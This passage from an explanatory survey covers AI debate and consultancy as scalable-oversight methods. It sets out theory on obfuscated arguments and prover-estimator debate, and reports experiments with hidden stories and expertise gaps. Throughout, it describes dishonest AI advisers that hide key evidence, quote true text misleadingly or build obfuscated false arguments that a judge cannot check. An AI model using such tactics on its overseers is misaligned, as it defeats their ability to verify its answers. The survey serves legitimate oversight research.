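Two well-known biases could produce this pattern. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. It could explain why people moved towards GPT-4's answer when they read it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It could explain why research made people more certain. They may have found support for part of GPT-4's explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion.

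One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both options began with the same words, and GPT-4's explanation correctly identified this overlap. The real difference was between *klaku* and *krixa*. GPT-4's list suggested looking up those two words, but it also suggested checking that the opening meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming that meaning would verify part of the explanation without showing which option was better. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

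Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because web pages may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Because this group was so small and was not randomly assigned, its results cannot show how much GPT-4's answers influenced the people who saw them.

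Hiding the adviser's answer might reduce these biases, but Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers can often guess it. Someone judging whether a new model is trustworthy will expect its answer to be yes, and may already believe that because the model is so competent at other things.

### What questions can bring out

Questioning can expose an adviser that is unsure or inconsistent, as it did in many of the 40 conversations where people worked around GPT-3.5's mistakes. It can also bring out a fact that the judge already knows or can use to work out the answer. But an adviser that lies competently or is sincerely mistaken may never contradict itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from consultancy for human judges, whose accuracy was 51% before it and 49% after.

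Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count an adviser's reply as evidence only if the judge can check it in a way that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the adviser says. Their example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking ten at random against fixed records will expose the problem 20% of the time, however clever the adviser is. Asking the adviser for clarification may help the judge decide what to check next, but Zhang and colleagues do not count the reply as evidence.

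Checks like this require records that the judge can consult. Questioning is therefore most useful when it breaks an unverifiable claim into parts, some of which the judge can verify. Without such checks, a claim that survives questioning may be no more reliable than one that does not. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

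The judge also has to know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues write that in the first consultancy experiments with human judges, many errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who has not read the arrivals log may not think to ask whether the ferry's entry was later corrected, and an adviser rewarded for being convincing has no reason to mention the correction.

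## How debate could let a weak judge decide, and what the theory requires

A judge who questions one adviser has to notice alone what the adviser left out. Debate gives that job to a second adviser who gains by pointing it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
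3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should continue until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. Nobody needs to list every advantage of both places, because debaters who always choose their strongest reply will follow the one line of argument that matters.

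Debate rewards honesty only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They accept that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

### Checking a sum of 1,024 numbers

Suppose a ferry company has passenger records for 1,024 sailings. The judge wants the total but has time to look up only one sailing. Alice says the total is 300,100, when it is really 300,000. The debate goes like this:

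1. Alice states one total for the first 512 sailings and another for the last 512. The judge checks that they add up to 300,100.
2. Bob says which of the two is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half into two groups of 256 and states a total for each, and Bob disputes one of them.
4. After ten splits a single sailing is left, and the judge looks it up.

Two correct halves cannot add up to a false total, so Alice has to misstate at least one of them. She might say 148,000 and 152,100, when the second half carried 152,000. Bob disputes the second half, and Alice then has to misstate at least one of its two quarters. Eventually she has to claim something like 412 passengers on a sailing whose record shows 312. If her total had been right, she could have stated the true figure at every split, and the last number would have matched the record whichever groups Bob disputed.

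The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions and looking up 1,024 numbers. For about a million sailings, twenty splits would be enough. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit, where the judge tests only one number.

All this requires a record that the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails can't be useful if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate can greatly reduce how much of a source the judge has to check, but the judge must still be able to settle the last disputed point.

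### What perfect debaters could achieve

The general version of this result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one adviser supplies an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can answer questions in the class NP.

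A second debater adds a further condition. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question *q* if

there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In other words, she can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play leads to the right answer.

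The board game Go shows why this is plausible. A novice cannot work out whether the first player can force a win, but two perfect players could settle the question by playing a game. The novice would only have to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

The theorem depends heavily on optimal play, in which debaters always find the best statement among an astronomical number of possibilities. No real AI system can do this. The judge also has to apply *H* without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They value it for showing that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, could be the limit.

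### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate the judge needs to read. They use a technique called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ferry example, Alice would state the totals for all the groups at once, and Bob would dispute one addition.

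If the calculation consists of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Bob's pointer takes up log₂ *s* of them, and the other three are the values Alice claims for the step's two inputs and its result. For a calculation of about a million steps, this is 23 bits. The judge cannot read far fewer bits, because a judge who reads *k* bits can use at most 2*ᵏ* different positions, so if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The researchers also proved that reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide.

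The debaters in this analysis are again all-powerful, and Alice's written calculation can be enormous. A logical step with two inputs is far easier to judge than a step of an argument in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

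### The image game

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on a game that needs no language. Two players saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that the players revealed. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and could choose which ones to show but could not falsify them.

The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies to win. In these debates, the liar had to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could switch to whichever wrong digit fit the revealed pixels.

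These numbers are mainly of historical interest. Random pixels are a weak comparison, since a single adviser who chose the pixels might have done as well as the debaters. A 2026 version of the game, played on six sets of images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, included such an adviser. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, the adviser chose whichever answer and cells the judge would rate most highly. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells and tried to undermine the first player's answer.

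The results depended on whether the judge had learned to expect selected evidence. A judge trained only on random cells was easy to exploit, and the harder the adviser searched for convincing cells, the more often it settled on a wrong answer. Accuracy under consultancy fell by 3% to 23%, depending on the images, while accuracy under debate hardly changed. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than consultancy with an adviser that did not try to choose persuasive cells. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the first player from exploiting the judge's errors, which is useful but is not the advantage expected from complexity theory.

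When the experimenters trained the judge on the cells that each protocol produced, debate no longer outperformed consultancy. On the digits, a judge that saw only the cells was right 95.8% of the time under consultancy and at most 92.3% under debate. A judge that also saw the adviser's answer did best by mostly accepting it. The experimenters do not rule out that debate would do better on other tasks. Identifying a picture from four well-chosen cells takes little of the long chain of reasoning that the ferry total needs, so an opponent has few chances to help.

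### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could win the argument about the ferry total because he could add up each group himself. Suppose instead that counting the passengers on a single sailing takes days, so neither debater can do it for more than a few. Both know from the company's ticket revenue that 300,100 is too high, but neither knows which of Alice's figures is wrong. Bob now has to guess at every split. If there is only one false entry, he reaches it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If he misses it, the last number is correct, and Alice wins with a total that both debaters know is false.

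An argument like Alice's is called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run the test and be confident that she is wrong about some range, but he would have to factor the number to say which one.

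The judge cannot solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he insists that the argument must have a flaw, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The problem also arises outside mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments emerged unplanned in earlier debate experiments, which Barnes reported in 2020.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, sets two goals for such a protocol. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments should stay fixed however long the computation is. If two AI systems debated a contract, for example, a person would judge the same small number of sentences however long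 the contract was.

The researchers proved that protocols can meet both goals in several settings, including one where human judgments are partly random, so the same question may get different answers. They also used Lean, a computer proof checker, to verify the main theorem for that setting.

In the ferry example, Alice would have to work out and publish all 1,024 passenger counts, with their running totals. An honest Bob could go through the same steps and point to the first error. The argument would no longer contain any claims that are too hard to check, where a flaw could go unnoticed.

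But writing everything down can take a lot of work. An AI system that had written a large change to a program would also have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 game avoided this work because the debaters went into detail only where they disagreed. The theorems also don't apply when an AI system reaches an answer but can't spell out an argument for it that humans could judge step by step.

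### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
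5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's probability is, and she gains only if she names the direction of the error correctly. In the final round, the human's judgment determines the size of the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

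Bob gives the obfuscated ferry total almost no chance of being right. He doesn't know where the false entry is, so he gives each half a 50% chance, each quarter 75%, and so on down to 1,023/1,024 for each single sailing. Alice doesn't know where it is either. If she says Bob is too pessimistic about a sailing, she gains 1/1,024 when the entry is right and loses 1,023/1,024 in the one case in 1,024 when it is wrong. On average she gains nothing, so Bob's verdict on the total stands even though he never found the false entry.

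The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels of splitting and *ρ* a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has an argument no more fragile than *ρ*, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob, using only moderately more computation than hers, that keeps her average reward over many questions to at most

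(share of questions she answers correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

Here *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If *η* is small enough, Alice can come close to an honest debater's reward only by being right almost every time.

The measure of fragility is a number *ρ*. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors coincide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give as one example the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared. So *ρ* is 4, regardless of how many studies there are.

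The ferry total is much less stable, because an error in any one of the 1,024 entries makes it wrong. At each split, an error in either half makes the sum wrong, so *ρ* is 2. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward after ten levels is then 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, and Bob has to make *η* smaller than that. His computation grows with 1/*η*², which is then over four million, so writing out all 1,024 entries would take less work. The protocol saves work only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split. The number of subclaims also has to stay small, because Bob's computation grows exponentially with it.

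The protocol rejects correct but fragile arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. The first part of the theorem also requires the AI system to know the answer to every subclaim. Nobody has shown how many important questions meet this requirement, or how many have correct arguments that are not fragile.

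A second theorem covers training. It assumes that Alice settles on the strategy that does best against Bob's best response, and that both conditions hold for all but a tiny share of questions. Under these assumptions, she answers nearly every question correctly. No one has proved that real training would lead her to that strategy. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

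### Proofs with only one adviser

Debate's guarantees also assume that one debater is willing to argue for the truth. Some of the newest work tries to drop that assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols in which a single adviser proves to an efficient judge that it carried out a long computation correctly, even though some steps involve asking a human for a judgment.

If the answer depends on every one of those human judgments, a lone adviser can falsify one and hope the judge doesn't check it. With no opponent to point to the false one, the judge has to check them all. The protocols avoid this when the computation is robust, meaning the final answer would stay the same if a few human judgments changed. They also work when the human's answers follow a certain kind of algebraic formula, which is harder to imagine in practice. Developers might make a task robust by rephrasing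 each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help if people make independent mistakes, but not if they share a misconception.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also gives new proofs for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgment. Both recent ways around debate's difficulties, one relying on robust computations and the other on stable arguments, exclude conclusions that depend on every part of the computation or argument being right.

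### When the human checks and makes mistakes

In all these protocols, the human's judgments define what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues treat the human as somebody who can make mistakes while checking an AI adviser's claim. Their theory needs two bounds for each check:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the human carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the human does carry it out correctly.

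A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The human keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number each time the claim passes a round. If the claim fails a round, the human rejects it. If the score reaches 1/*δ*, the human accepts the claim, where *δ* is the risk the human is willing to take of accepting a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the human will accept a false claim with probability at most *δ*, however the adviser adapts its answers. This is because the expected score for a false claim never rises from one round to the next. A score that starts at 1, can't be negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A second theorem shows that, if there is time for enough checks, the human will accept a true claim with probability at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that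 the adviser answers adequately and the human checks correctly.

The two theorems favour different numbers of checks, because each extra check makes it more likely that a false claim will be caught but also that a true one will be rejected by mistake. Suppose the conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, and the organiser checks requirements at random, possibly drawing the same one twice. Each check misses the fault with probability 0.95, so the chance of missing it every time first falls below 5% after 59 checks. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would find the fault for certain.

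The organiser's mistakes make the comparison worse. The table assumes that the organiser does 99% of checks correctly and that the adviser always supplies the right records.

| | Random checks | Each requirement once |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 60 | 20 |
| Chance of accepting the faulty schedule | at most 5% | at most 1% |
| Chance of accepting a faultless schedule | at least 55% | at least 82% |

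Random checks are worthwhile when a false claim would fail a large share of them. If a faulty schedule broke at least half its requirements, five random checks would reduce the risk of missing the fault to about 3%, whether the list had 20 requirements or 20,000. Some mathematical tasks allow checks like this. For instance, a simple randomised test for the product of two large tables of numbers exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, wherever the mistake is.

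Small checks can also help when the full check is too hard for a person to do reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five randomised tests of a product met both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. However, they assumed rather than measured how demanding each task would be for a person. Splitting a review into parts helps only if each part is easy enough to make up for the extra chances to make a mistake.

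The organiser may still follow up a suspicion, for example that one speaker has two sessions at once. Such a check counts towards the guarantee only if the organiser mixes it with random checks at a rate fixed beforehand. If half the checks are random and the other half find nothing, the organiser needs 119 checks instead of 59.

### Whether human judgment can be the foundation

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers mistakes in checking against a correct record. Debate is meant to cover questions where the final step may be a human's opinion, and the theorems offer no guarantee if that opinion is wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, selecting or training better judges, or identifying the kinds of question that people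 judge badly. They thought judges above some threshold of reliability would be good enough, but considered it an open question whether humans are above it.

Critics of debate have illustrated the objection with a debate that settles every physics question by Newton's laws. Even if the debaters played perfectly, the verdicts would be wrong for objects moving near the speed of light. An optimist can reply that Newton's laws work well within their limits and that people can learn where those limits are. The hard case is when the AI systems have found the better theory but no oversight method gets them to reveal it.

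Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic about the prospects for aligning advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, discussed scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records that Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

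The theorems assume reliable human judgments, so they cannot settle that dispute. Irving is also cautious about the experimental evidence. He has pointed out that it all comes from models still below human level in important respects, and he expects a significant change once models become better than the people who supervise them.

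## Debate experiments in which the judge sees only quotations from a hidden text

Debate works only if the judge can settle the last disputed point. The best-known experiments make this possible by hiding a story from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it. Most of the stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset that supplied the timed reading questions in Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Its texts average 5,000 tokens, and people who had read the whole text wrote the multiple-choice questions about it. Human readers answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but people under a tight time limit answered only about half, so skimming is often not enough.

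A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers choose a hard question and keep two of its answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.
2. Two debaters read the story, and each argues for one answer.
3. The judge, who has not read the story, sees their arguments and the passages they quote.
4. Software marks a quotation as genuine if the words appear in the story.
5. The judge picks an answer or says how probable each one is.

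The debaters have more information than the judge because only they can read the full text. The texts are mostly old science fiction stories, so judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Researchers still use this design, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used software to check that each quotation exactly matched a passage in the hidden text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. They told judges to trust only the quotations that passed.

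The mark turns part of an unverifiable claim into something the judge can check. Suppose an adviser says that the ferry from Varnes was on time and quotes "Arrived 10:30" from the arrivals log. The mark proves that the log contains those words, but not that the entry is about the same ferry or that nobody corrected it on the next line. The judge still depends on the debaters for context and interpretation.

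### How a true quotation can mislead

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes a debate about "The Cool War", a short story about rival spies. The question was why Pashkov, a Soviet agent, sold small arms to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

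The debater with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and seems to answer the question. The other debater quoted a later report that the Cubans had been arrested and were blaming "a fat little Russian" for framing them. After these opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance of being right.

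In the next round, the debater with the right answer pointed out that the report of the arrests also mentioned small arms, and quoted a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge now gave the right answer a 60% chance, but still wanted to see the lines around the sale. These showed Pashkov slipping an invoice into his pocket. The same debater also quoted a later passage in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice on the front seat of a stolen car. After reading both passages, the judge finally gave the right answer a 99% chance. The quotation of Pashkov's remark was still genuine, but the judge now knew that he had made the remark to the people he was about to frame.

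Another judge discussed the same question with a single consultant, who defended the wrong answer with the same remark. When the judge asked what evidence there might be for the other answer, the consultant mentioned the arrests but not the invoice in the car. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked this question to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often debate keeps a judge from choosing the wrong answer.

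### Two experiments that found no benefit

The first experiments with QuALITY let the judge look briefly at the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question.

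| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 63% to 70% |
| The story and the excerpts | 72% to 74% |
| The story, the excerpts and the arguments | 68% to 72% |

The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, which might have been the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also selected the better half of 32 judges in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who had only the story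 and the excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, both groups gave wrong answers about 13% of the time.

Some of the questions were hard to debate usefully because they asked about matters such as a story's mood, and a reader could reasonably defend either answer. When a question had a clear factual answer, writers defending the wrong one sometimes took facts out of context or lied, but their opponents could point to the facts.

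Michael and colleagues suggest another explanation, that judges may have learned more by skimming the story than by reading the debaters' arguments. In their own experiment, judges could not see the story.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single consultant defended a randomly assigned answer. The consultant had twice the space, so the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate.

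Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story. The researchers estimated that even someone with the full text would score only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

They also scored each judge's final probabilities, using

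log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better on average by stopping immediately. They were right in 74% of consultancies, but their average was still low because confident mistakes lose many points under the scoring formula. A judge who gives the right answer a 5% chance scores −4.3 before any deduction for length.

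The researchers read the sessions in which judges went wrong and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Failed debates had different causes:

- In 46%, the honest debater had not used important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
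- In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had decided the matter.

Only about 25 debates failed, so these percentages are rough. The last problem is easy to fix by requiring another round before the verdict. A dishonest consultant who hides evidence is harder to deal with, and Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as advisers become more capable.

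Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at choosing evidence. Its debates contained 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what it quoted was repeated. In its debate about "The Cool War", both sides kept citing Pashkov's remark about a disturbance, and after four rounds the judge still gave each answer a 50% chance of being right.

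GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were wrong more often, 26% of the time, when GPT-4 defended the right answer.

The comparison between human debate and consultancy is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, after some participants had changed. The difference between the two was only just statistically significant, both before and after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges.

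### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues got better results from models a few months later. Their main debater was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. For each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The judges were several language models and 21 people, who answered 47 questions. The table shows the results for the best model judge, which was also GPT-4 Turbo, alongside the results from 2023.

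| Advisers and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers and judges (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 advisers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo advisers, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
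| GPT-4 Turbo advisers and judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The model judge did no better than chance without help, so it was evidently not recalling the stories from its training. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and its score with the full text. Human judges were more accurate than the model, and those who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Combining six people's verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

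It isn't clear why debate between models helped human judges here but not in 2023. Choosing the best of 16 arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because human judges still reached at least 86% when Khan and colleagues left out that step in an early trial with GPT-4. However, the prompts, questions and judges were different.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as the debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models and had them compete. A debater's win rate was the share of debates in which the judge chose its answer, averaged over both sides of each question. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could use it to improve debaters on questions that nobody can check.

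The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The researchers suspect that the models' training had already made them good at defending true answers, so the search for persuasive arguments mainly improved their defence of false ones.

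The 2023 results are consistent with this trend. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised the judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates against itself, the judge's accuracy also rose, by 4 percentage points. But all the models in these experiments had been trained to be helpful and honest, and some of Khan and colleagues' debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The trend might not hold for a model that is willing and able to deceive.

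### Better judgment or better evidence

Debate might help the judge because arguing exposes bad reasoning, or because it brings the right passages to the judge's attention. The experiments mostly support the second explanation. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters present only quotations, the model judge was much more accurate than when it also read their arguments. When the debaters could present only arguments, its accuracy fell. Of the human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

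A judge needs more than a large amount of evidence. In 2023, human consultants quoted more per round than debaters and revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with the debaters' 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate. Judges seem to do better when somebody with an interest in the other answer also chooses what they see. That would explain why double consultancy, in which the two advisers never see each other's arguments, did almost as well as debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments.

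An opponent can also make silence informative. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the arrivals log contains a correction to the ferry's entry. If there is one, an opponent who has read the log will find and quote it 80% of the time. When the opponent quotes nothing, the chance that a correction exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6, or about 17%.

With only a consultant who would never mention a correction, the judge would remain at 50%. An opponent is useful because no quotation can prove that something is absent from a text. But this works only if the opponent is good at finding evidence, and many of the honest debaters in these experiments were not.

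If debate helps mainly by finding evidence, it should help little when the judge can read the text. GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time with the whole story, compared with 76% with debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that, on three reading tasks, every model they used as a judge did best when it was simply given the article. Together with the two failures in 2022, this suggests that debate is a substitute for reading the source. It is most promising where a source exists but is too long for the overseer to read, as with the 1,300 transcripts that METR had six days to investigate.

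### When there is nothing to quote

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They write that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even with quotations, the right answer was hard to support in 26% of the debates that their human judges got wrong.

Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters on other subjects could provide evidence by running a disputed program, linking to web pages or even proposing an experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters argue about real factual claims and are instructed to give the web address of each source they use. The judge then has to decide whether the source is reliable, a problem that does not arise with a short story because the text itself determines what is true.

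Some knowledge may not be quotable. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, built up from many cases, which the expert may be unable to justify briefly. A capable model may have learned much of what it knows in the same way. There is also no passage that could settle whether a new AI system will behave safely once it has real power. The judge of a debate about that would have to evaluate the reasoning itself, and the experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence that debate helps with this. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), acknowledges that without an information gap, debate had not significantly outperformed asking the weaker model directly.

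## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks expertise

Debaters who have read a story hidden from the judge can settle a dispute by quoting it, but they have nothing to reveal when the judge can see everything and just understands it less well than they do. Suppose the judge cannot program and must say what a short piece of code returns for 8 and 3. The code writes down the remainder of 8 divided by 3, subtracts 3 from 8, and repeats both steps with the new number as long as it is above zero. One debater says the result is 22 and the other says 222.

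A programmer who follows the code line by line gets 222. Someone who partly recognises it as a routine for writing 8 in base 3 will expect 22, which the code would return if it divided by 3 at each step instead of subtracting. The judge already has the whole program, so quoting from it cannot resolve the disagreement. The honest debater can explain the steps, but the dishonest one can give an explanation that contains a mistake, and the judge has to work out which is right.

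An expertise gap is also a harder test of debate than hidden information, because a judge who can see all the material can try the question alone, and debate has to improve on that result. A judge who has not read a story can do little better than guess, so almost any genuine evidence helps.

### Weak models judging stronger ones

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024, with models that are now obsolete. They used nine sets of questions. For three, they hid an article from the judge, as in the experiments with stories. They hid nothing for the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and college-level questions about images. The debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

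Debate beat consultancy with a randomly assigned answer on every type of task. The comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favourable. These are the results for the text questions with nothing hidden:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
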